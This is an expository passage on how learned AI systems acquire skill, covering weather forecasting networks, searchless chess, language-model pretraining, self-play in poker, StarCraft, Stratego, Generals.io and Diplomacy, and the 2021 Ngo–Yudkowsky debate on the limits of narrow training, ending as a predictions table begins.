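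In a test on 2018, a year outside the training data, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. Most of the cases where HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in the training error. GraphCast also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, although it was not trained on cyclone tracks. It produces a forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

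Training GraphCast to minimise squared error made its long-range maps blurred. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to either town A or town B, with equal chances, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns the other half, when its squared error is 400 + 400 = 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 for both towns always has a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though the weather it describes will certainly not happen. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts in the way that most favoured it, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0 per cent of the comparisons. The blur is still a drawback for users who need to know how strong a storm might be.

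GenCast, which DeepMind published in December 2024, produces many possible forecasts instead of one average. It was more accurate than ECMWF's set of forecasts on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 targets. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its conventional one. Forecasters elsewhere can adapt a trained network to their own data, as *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes for Canada.

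### Chess without search, 2024

In both of these cases the right answers came from nature. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took them from a chess engine that looks ahead. They wanted to know whether a network that had seen enough of the engine's judgements could pick strong moves without looking ahead itself.

They downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, s, which the researchers converted by a standard formula:

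chance of winning = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·s)) per cent

An advantage of one pawn, s = 100, gives about a 59 per cent chance of winning. The scale from 0 to 100 per cent was divided into 128 equal bins, and the network learned to predict the bin for a given position and move, using the same type of error measure as AlexNet. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

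The largest network had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It found the whole solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training set, so it could not have answered most of them from memory.

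Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. Playing on matters because the network had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and never deliver mate, so the researchers had Stockfish choose among those moves. The moves in clearly won positions therefore involved some search.

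In the researchers' tournament, the engine that supplied the labels was rated about 410 points above the network. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against it. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that a network trained this way could greatly surpass its source. AlphaZero differed because its search kept producing better targets than the output of the network it started from.

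*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) improved on this result using the same data. It spread each label over neighbouring bins, which closed the remaining gap to AlphaZero on puzzles, and Ruoss and colleagues adopted the technique. Programs that use search are still stronger overall. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero. These ratings come from a list for computer programs only and are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

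### What the data did not supply

Built-in structure can replace some training data. Jumper and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2's geometry for helping it learn efficiently from a limited number of protein structures. GraphCast applies the same learned rules at every point of an evenly spaced mesh around the globe, so each snapshot of the weather provides thousands of local training examples. Ruoss and colleagues built almost nothing about chess into their network, which read the position as a string of 77 characters, and they needed 15 billion labels. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team adapted a similar kind of network to the chessboard in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). At a comparable size, their network played better than Ruoss and colleagues' and used less computing power.

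The target had to be precise as well. The positions of a protein's atoms, tomorrow's air pressure and Stockfish's estimate are all numbers that a program can instantly compare with a prediction. The chess researchers also trained a smaller network to copy only the move Stockfish rated best. It solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for one that learned the value of every move, mainly because each position provides about thirty legal moves to learn from but only one best move.

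Other people had usually produced the recorded data, with great effort. If each of the 100,000 protein structures took only six months, together they represent 50,000 years of work. Lam and colleagues say that their method depends on data processed by conventional weather models and should not replace those models. Once such data is public, others can use it too. *OpenProteinSet* describes a copy of AlphaFold 2, trained on public data, that scored 73.8 out of 100 on proteins from the 2022 competition, compared with 74.6 for the original. However, the copy's additional training examples were generated using the original's weights.

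The same methods do badly where nobody has funded a large record of examples. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, folds into shapes as proteins do, and the teams at CASP16 had every technique that had worked for proteins. Yet almost all their RNA predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and the best learned methods did no better than traditional ones. RNA may be harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures exist to train on. Laboratories released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

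### Text, the record of everything

All of these networks are narrow. AlphaFold 2 cannot forecast rain. Text is different because people write about nearly everything, so one dataset covers thousands of domains at once. The training target is the same as AlexNet's, with the next word, or piece of a word, in place of the category:

−log p(next word | words so far)

A network has to add to predict what follows "17 + 25 =", translate to predict what follows a French sentence and the words "in English", and find a plausible reply to predict what follows the opening moves of a chess game. Nobody has to decide in advance which skills to teach. Researchers call this training on prediction "pretraining" because other kinds of training usually follow it.

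In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further change to its weights. It had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI researchers had found that prediction error on text falls along a power law as networks and datasets grow, which encouraged GPT-3's makers. In 2022 DeepMind showed that many large models had seen too little text for their size. Its Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, outperformed a model with four times as many weights and about a fifth of the data. Good text is limited, however, and Forethought judged in September 2026 that shortfalls in its quantity and quality were already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

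Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, a transformer that had learned chess only as one subject among many. It solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles, and its rating against programs was 1755, over 500 points below their chess specialist. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of a language model reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

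One explanation is that the training target rewards imitation, not quality. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a sceptical blog post, argues that a network trained to predict the next move in every recorded chess game will learn bad play along with good, because the record includes bad players. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is a partial answer. It trained on ordinary people's games and still played like a grandmaster, because Stockfish had judged the moves. No such judge exists for most of what people write, so developers add later stages of training that reward better answers, including reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The post expresses doubt that these stages can repair what pretraining has already taught, but offers no experiments.

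Pretraining blurred the line between narrow and general AI because it produced language models with one of the two usual signs of generality but not the other. They have a wide range of skills, but they need far more experience than a person to master something unfamiliar. Forethought notes that today's models understand the transformer, the network design on which they run, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, while a capable engineer might manage with the original paper and a few explanations. A model with thousands of skills could have learned each from its own large set of examples, or it could have learned something common to many of them. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples suggests at least some common machinery, but training data this broad makes it hard to tell an unfamiliar task from one that the network has met in another form.

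General systems have since begun to take on tasks that specialized systems handled. Google has moved most of the AlphaFold team's key members to other work as it concentrates on its general model, Gemini, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, which cites the Financial Times. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general coding agents on protein structure prediction. An automatically generated summary posted with the paper reports reasonable results when the agents could search databases of sequences and structures, and a sharp drop when they could not.

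## Self-play beyond board games, 2017 to 2026

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. In poker, players cannot see one another's cards, and in the video game StarCraft II they cannot see most of the map. The board game Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's help. Between 2017 and 2026 researchers tried self-play in all three. Hidden information made training unstable and, at first, very demanding of computing power, but it no longer prevents programs from outplaying the best people. Getting strangers to cooperate is harder, because a program cannot learn what strangers will do by playing with copies of itself.

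### Why hidden information matters

A chess move is good if the position after it is good, but the value of a poker bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should always fold, and if more often, always call. The player therefore needs to bluff at the right frequency, and a program that looks for a single best move will not find it.

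Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game of this kind. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the best strategy is to play each option a third of the time. A player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent each will lose on average to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins 40 per cent of the games and loses 30 per cent, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 per game. The even mixture has an exploitability of zero.

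Simple self-play can miss this mixture. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock. It trains against a copy of itself, learns that paper wins, and switches to paper. The copy now plays paper too, so the program switches to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but any version would lose every game to an opponent that plays the right counter.

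Over a full cycle, however, the program plays each option equally often, and that average is the best strategy. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, therefore trains each new strategy against the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### Poker

Poker programs get a similar result through regret minimisation. After each round, the program works out how much better or worse it would have done with each of its options and adds the difference to a running total, the regret for that option:

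R(a) = Σ_t [u_t(a) − u_t]

Here u_t is the program's payoff in round t, and u_t(a) is what action a would have earned. In the next round it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

Suppose the program plays scissors against rock and loses, for a payoff of −1. Rock would have tied and paper would have won, so the regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. In the next round it plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. If it plays paper against scissors, rock would have won and scissors would have tied, so the total regrets become 3 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The probabilities keep changing, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average approaches an equilibrium.

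In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a version of this method to beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes its successor, Pluribus, which played the usual six-player game.

Pluribus started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, simulated the actions that player had not taken, and updated its regrets, which track how much better each action would have done. It could do this because it knew the strategy every player was using. To keep the number of situations manageable, it treated similar hands alike and considered only 1 to 14 bet sizes in any situation. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Pluribus used no neural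 network, so its success is evidence about self-play but not about gradient descent.

Pluribus also looked ahead during a match, but simple lookahead can fail when information is hidden. A rock-paper-scissors program that assumes its opponent will reply with the even mixture finds that all three options are worth zero, so it may settle on always playing rock, which an opponent could exploit. Pluribus avoided this by letting every player choose among four ways of continuing beyond the limit of its lookahead: its precomputed strategy, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Lopsided plans then scored badly because at least one of those continuations would exploit them. Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it might hold before playing the one it had.

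With more than two players, a player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy can still lose on average. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If three players each calculate a different one and take their place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried to beat strong players instead of looking for an equilibrium.

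Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Against single professionals playing with five copies of Pluribus, it won 32 thousandths, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant on a one-sided test, though each is only about twice its standard error. Pluribus never changed its strategy, yet the professionals found no weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Self-play probably worked without a guarantee partly because poker offers little to gain from cooperating and most hands quickly come down to two players.

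### Leagues of opponents in StarCraft and Dota

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the area around their own units. There are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with these cycles.

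DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players, rather than starting it from random play. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. The recordings mattered because random experiments rarely lead to a new strategy. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, and it is extremely unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. In a smaller version of the experiment, an agent trained without human data was rated 149, compared with 418 for the game's own "Very Easy" opponent and 1,540 for the agent that used human data throughout training.

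DeepMind then trained the agents in a league. Copies of each agent joined the league at intervals and stayed there unchanged, so that later agents continued to meet old strategies. The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played about a third of their games against the current agents and most of the rest against past players, choosing each opponent B with a probability proportional to

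(1 − w_B)^p

where w_B is the share of games the agent wins against B and p is a constant. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three past players 100, 80 and 40 per cent of the time. The weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent plays the third opponent in 90 per cent of these games and never plays the first.

The league also included exploiters, which did not need to be good all-round players. Some trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while others looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Once an exploiter succeeded, or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. In the smaller experiments, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, nearly the same as the 1,540 reached by training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But its win rate against the past version of itself that was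 hardest to beat averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824.

DeepMind (2019) announced in January that an early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals by five games to none each. Its agents had each played for up to 200 years of game time. One of the professionals then won a live game against a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. Vinyals and colleagues report the final version's experience in steps instead of years. Each of 12 agents trained for 44 days, processing about 50,000 steps a second, with each step used twice. At an average of 0.37 seconds between steps, that is very roughly 1,100 years of play per agent.

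The final agents used the camera view and could take no more than 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. They played under anonymous accounts on the public European server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as play "without any game restrictions", although the agents used only four of the seven maps then in rotation. The test also did not measure how exploitable the agents were, because opponents did not know who they were facing and had little opportunity to study AlphaStar and plan against it.

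OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Its agents trained mostly against their current selves and otherwise against past versions, and OpenAI estimated that they gained about 45,000 years of experience in ten months. They did not train on human games, but OpenAI's engineers designed rewards for intermediate successes as well as for winning. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and the engineers simplified some rules and scripted some of the agents' decisions. In April 2019 the agents beat OG, the reigning world champions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

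Brown and Sandholm noted that August that people had learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota programs with experience. They suggested that the cause might be the training methods, which were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Both games are effectively two-player zero-sum games, since a Dota team has a single goal and can communicate freely. A program close to an equilibrium should therefore have remained hard to beat however long people studied it.

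### Stratego and the falling cost

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em, so methods that keep track of every hidden possibility do not work. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game only from self-play, over 5.5 billion games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the website Gravon. DeepNash occasionally lost to an old program that attacked recklessly with its strongest pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a perfect equilibrium strategy might lose such games, because it guarantees only the average result.

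*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeepNash's ranking overstated its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and at the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Sokota and colleagues built their own program, Ataraxos, for a small fraction of what DeepNash cost.

Ataraxos plays against its current self, without a league, and prevents cycling by limiting how its strategy can change. In simplified form, each update chooses the strategy π that maximises

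Σ_a π(a)·q(a) − α·D(π, ρ) − β·D(π, π_old)

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and α and β are constants. D(π, ρ) = Σ_a π(a)·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far one strategy is from another. The reference strategy ρ moves pieces more or less at random, and π_old is the strategy before the update. In rock-paper-scissors, with the even mixture as ρ, always playing rock costs α·log 3, or about 1.1α, while the even mixture costs nothing. The first penalty thus pulls a player who favours rock back towards the middle, and the second prevents it from jumping to another extreme. Instead of going round in circles, the strategy spirals inwards. Over the course of training Ataraxos relaxes the first penalty, which would otherwise make it play too randomly, and takes smaller steps.

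Once the strategy is trained, a second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible arrangements, plays out the candidate moves against a copy of itself, and makes one more update of the same kind. Without the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained strategy, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached with no search. It was learning to exploit quirks of its own copy that other opponents did not share.

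In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win, so he had the chance and a reason to look for weaknesses. The match was a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games, although it involved only one opponent. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

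Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash used about 34 times as many games, and each cost between 0.05 and 0.08 cents, compared with about 0.005 cents here. Much of the drop in price per game came from a simulator that runs on graphics chips and processes millions of moves a second.

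### Generals.io, 2026

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler training method. In the online game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid and try to find and capture each other's base, seeing only the squares next to their own. The agent trained entirely against its current self, without human games, a league or past versions of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. A small bonus for varied play discouraged it from settling on one strategy too soon.

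The two bases normally start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures the opponent's base by chance. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart each time the agent won 60 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

For their deployed strategy, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. This average beat the latest version in almost every comparison, and from the 4,000th round on it led by an average of 65 rating points. They suggest that the average retains skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of fictitious play without needing a complete record of past play. They also trained only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most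 from the network's predictions, which halved the time per round.

Training took seven days on four graphics chips and covered about 40 billion turns, or around 630 years of play at the game's normal speed of two turns a second. The agent then played on the public ladder for two months from 8 April 2026, running on a laptop without a graphics chip. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some games played after June, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. It beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, by 32 games to 18.

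The match against Mithraaaa is the strongest evidence, since 256 games gave a very good player plenty of time to find a weakness. The ladder ratings depend more on assumptions. Straka and colleagues recalculated them from 173,776 games, and the agent came first under every setting they tried. But one way of allowing for inactive players lowered the probability that it was the strongest of the regular players from about 98 to about 70 per cent.

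### What the lower cost implies

The low cost means a university laboratory can now build a superhuman player for a competitive game that it can simulate quickly. It also suggests that leagues and designed rewards partly made up for too little training. When Straka and colleagues added rewards for gaining territory and armies, the player's rating improved by about 150 points after one day of training but only about 90 after two. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, with players choosing among nine actions for each square, so success there without human games doesn't prove that AlphaStar could have managed without them.

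The newer programs also need less experience than the older ones, but still far more than a person gets. If a lifetime is ten games a day for fifty years, as in the earlier chess comparison, DeepNash played about 30,000 lifetimes of Stratego and Ataraxos about 900. Sokota and colleagues applied the same design to other games, including *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, but trained new networks for each. Training new networks for each game is typical of narrow AI, even at a price several hundred times lower.

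### When other people matter

Sokota and colleagues also trained Ataraxos for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. It averaged between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25, depending on the number of players, but its partners were copies of itself.

In self-play, an agent's partners are copies of itself, so they can settle on arbitrary conventions. In Hanabi, two copies might come to use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card", which would work as long as both used it. A human partner would take the hint literally. Training doesn't favor the human convention, because copies can earn a full score with either.

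Diplomacy shows the same problem between rivals. Seven players compete for control of Europe and write their orders at the same time. Players can't advance far alone, because an attack usually needs the support of a neighbour, who is free to break a promise. In 2021 researchers at Facebook used self-play and no human data to train an agent for a version of the game without conversation. It beat top human players in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, it scored less than an equal share when it played with six agents trained on human games, and one of those agents scored almost nothing when it played with six self-play agents. The rules and the method were nearly the same in both games. But with seven players, each population had developed its own conventions for whom to support and when, and an agent from outside could not coordinate with it.

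Meta, as Facebook's parent company had become, solved this by anchoring self-play to human behaviour. Its researchers first trained a network on recorded games to predict the probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a. The agent then chose its actions with probabilities proportional to

τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

where u(a) is the expected result of the action and λ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose people choose A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, while the agent estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.6. With λ at 0.1 it chooses A 77 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.02 only 6 per cent. This formula comes from the same kind of penalty that Ataraxos uses, but with human play as the reference instead of near-random moves. The agent also assumes that the other players behave in roughly human ways, and so the values it learns are values against people. In a tournament of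 200 games without conversation, with 62 human participants, two agents of this kind finished first and third in the ratings.

Meta's Cicero added conversation in 2022. Its language model was trained on internet text and then on about 13 million messages from 40,000 online games of Diplomacy. Each turn, the planning part predicted every player's moves from the board and the messages so far, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages consistent with those moves and with the moves the plan sought from the recipient. Filters removed nonsense and messages that would hurt Cicero's position. Without the human messages, nothing in self-play would have rewarded the agents for continuing to use English.

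Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. It played at the level of a strong human, below the superhuman level of Pluribus and Ataraxos, and many of its opponents were ordinary players.

Self-play therefore produces sound skill when a program can reproduce the rules and the players' interests are opposed. When success depends on how people actually behave, it needs outside data. Six-player poker falls between these cases, and only results against professionals could show whether self-play was enough. Sokota and colleagues list financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as real situations with hidden information, and they think practical AI is within reach wherever engineers can build a fast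 and accurate simulator. A negotiation simulator would have to reproduce how the other negotiators behave. Meta could approximate Diplomacy players because a website had recorded their games for years, but few real negotiations leave comparable records.

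## The 2021 argument over what narrow training can reach

The programs that mastered chess, Go and Stratego practised far more than any person could. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, argued that this makes a high score poor evidence of intelligence. With unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build knowledge into a program, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task, so the score doesn't show how well the program would handle other tasks. Much of Deep Blue's chess skill came from expert knowledge that IBM built in, while DeepMind's AlphaZero got its skill from practice games.

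Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure takes account of the range of tasks, how far each one goes beyond what the system has already met (the generalisation difficulty), the knowledge the system starts with (its priors) and its experience. If we leave out the weights that his full formula gives to different tasks, and compare systems that reach the same level of skill, the measure is roughly

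intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs learn a new card game equally well, the game is equally difficult for both, and both start with 2 units of built-in knowledge. One then needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 28. Their totals are 3 and 30, so the first scores ten times as high as the second.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) builds on this definition and treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can pick up a broader range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that efficient learning is only one sign of intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of tests inspired by Chollet, still justifies them by arguing that enough built-in knowledge or training data can give a system high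 skill and so hide how well it generalises.

Chollet's argument is about what a high score fails to prove. It doesn't settle whether some skills are too expensive for even the richest developer to train, which Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about in September 2021.

### Where the limit lies

The two debated in a text channel moderated by Nate Soares, and kept returning to GPT-3, then a year old. Yudkowsky thought it worked by combining an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns. He called pattern use shallow when it needs many close examples, and thinking deep when it invents new concepts where examples are lacking. The difference is one of degree, and he thought AlphaGo had probably thought more deeply than Deep Blue, although less deeply than some people had expected Go to require.

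Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that gradient descent can produce some skills without much general intelligence, and Ngo challenged Yudkowsky by asking where the limit was. Ngo expected narrow AI to become better at scientific research than a dull person (a "village idiot", in their phrase) before anyone built general AI. Yudkowsky expected narrow AI not to overtake human scientists. If both were right, narrow training would reach its limit somewhere between the dull person and Einstein. But those two have almost the same kind of brain and, on Yudkowsky's own view, the same core of general intelligence, which chimpanzees lack. Ngo thought it would be odd for a very different kind of learning to stop in such a narrow gap.

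Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit lay below the dull person. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they discussed it by comparing GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo thought GPT-3 might already talk more sensibly about abstract science than such a person. Yudkowsky thought the person was far ahead and, with enough pay and perhaps a year with an editor, could learn to write more coherently than GPT-3 about one narrow subject.

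Ngo suggested having people study an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as whether inflation rises when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation, write their own and be told whether these sounded real. They moved on without agreeing on a design. Ngo was comparing what people and GPT-3 could do, while Yudkowsky, like Chollet, also wanted to consider how much training each had needed.

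Ngo's comparison also sets a low bar. He agreed that a person at the 10th percentile is very unlikely to contribute to scientific progress, so a system could outperform that person at science without being able to do science. Yudkowsky thought that much of what universities publish only rearranges scientific sentences, and that GPT-3 did the same less well.

Ngo's better reason for expecting narrow systems to go far in science was that evolution has done very little to adapt human brains to it. In football, which is closer to what our bodies evolved for, specialised ability easily beats general brilliance, and he saw no reason why specialised training should not do the same in research. Yudkowsky answered that whatever lets people invent aqueducts also lets them do a great many other things, so nobody should expect to get a system that can do science but lacks those other abilities.

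A similar coincidence came up when Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky thought that such a civilisation might never get much past today's science. Ngo found it suspicious that humanity would be so close to the barrier. Yudkowsky replied that this was no coincidence, because a species that could do science with less intelligence would have done it earlier. This is a good explanation of why science is barely within human reach, but we can't infer from it where gradient descent stops, because a network does not have to acquire abilities in the order that humans did.

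### Why invention might be out of reach

Yudkowsky's example of a task beyond shallow thought was designing nanotechnology, meaning machines built from molecular parts. His reasons came up at different points in the conversation. Together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Shallow methods need many examples close to the problem.
2. Inventing something as new as nanotechnology takes concepts that nobody has had yet.
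3. Nobody can afford the examples in such a domain, because real tests are expensive and simulating a billion of them is impossibly so.
4. Training a second network to generate the examples does not help, because that network would need the examples too.

If all four hold, a system that designs nanotechnology must think deeply. Yudkowsky limited the conclusion to methods people are likely to find before they build general AI. He accepted that a superintelligence could build almost any kind of mind on purpose.

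Shallow learning needs close examples almost by definition, since that is what Yudkowsky meant by shallow, but much depends on what counts as close. Strong Go programs can handle positions that were not in their training. Yudkowsky recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. He was also tempted to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still fail to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He held back because Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown how close such tasks are. Neither man had a measure of closeness that would decide these cases in advance.

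On new concepts, Ngo suggested that a car has thousands of parts and that building early engines did not depend much on deep principles. Yudkowsky said that steam engines had not worked until people had the mathematics of heat. The history favours Ngo more than Yudkowsky allowed. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, though James Watt's improvements in between drew on measurements of heat. Trial and error can therefore come before theory, at least where trials are easy to run.

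Ngo also wondered whether discoveries come from flashes of insight, which might be a kind of pattern-matching. Yudkowsky replied that the flashes come to people who are already looking in sensible places, guided by intuitions they learned from past successes and failures. If he is right, a network could in principle acquire the same intuitions given enough examples of success and failure, so the question is again how hard those examples are to get.

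That price depends on how many examples the method needs, which is not fixed at a billion. AlphaFold 2 learned from far fewer known structures, and Ataraxos needed only a small fraction of DeepNash's games. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he spoke of the samples needed at a civilisation's current level of AI technology. The premise can therefore stop being true as methods improve.

The regress in the fourth premise has a sound basis in information theory. Suppose a network learns about some part of the world, X, only through a dataset D, and then generates samples G. In that case

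I(X; G) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated samples cannot contain more information about the world than the data did.

However, the obstacle is sometimes computation rather than a lack of information. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still needed millions of games to work out a small part of what they imply. Similarly, chemists know the equations that govern molecules but don't have enough computing power to solve them exactly for large molecules. A network might learn from a limited number of careful calculations and then predict the results of the rest.

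Training in a learned simulator saves money if the simulator needs far fewer real trials than the system would. If a system needs a billion trials and each real one costs $1,000, practice costs a trillion dollars. A simulator that can learn from 100,000 real trials costs $100 million to train, and a billion simulated trials at a hundredth of a cent each add only $100,000. But if the simulator itself needs a billion real trials, the developers save nothing. Yudkowsky's regress therefore holds only in domains where learning to simulate the task takes about as many real trials as learning to do it. Invention may often be such a domain, because inventors look for designs unlike existing ones, and a learned simulator is least reliable far from its training data.

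Yudkowsky raised the regress in reply to Ngo. Ngo had found the case for deep thought fairly persuasive and accepted that a system like AlphaFold does only a small part of the work, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems, for instance by training one to make up for another's shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky pointed to the missing samples and added that people would take easier profits instead, leaving world GDP largely unaffected. Ngo did not dispute the regress. He said that thinking about nanotechnology made him expect general AI later, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow systems.

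People can also do the deep steps themselves. Yudkowsky described science as some very shallow steps, many medium ones and occasional very deep ones, all of which are needed for a result. If the deep steps take a tenth of the time on a project, perfectly automating everything else would make the project at most ten times faster. That would be an enormous gain from narrow AI, though the time people need for the deep steps would still limit the speed.

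### The predictions

The two committed themselves on several skills during these conversations.

| Skill | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
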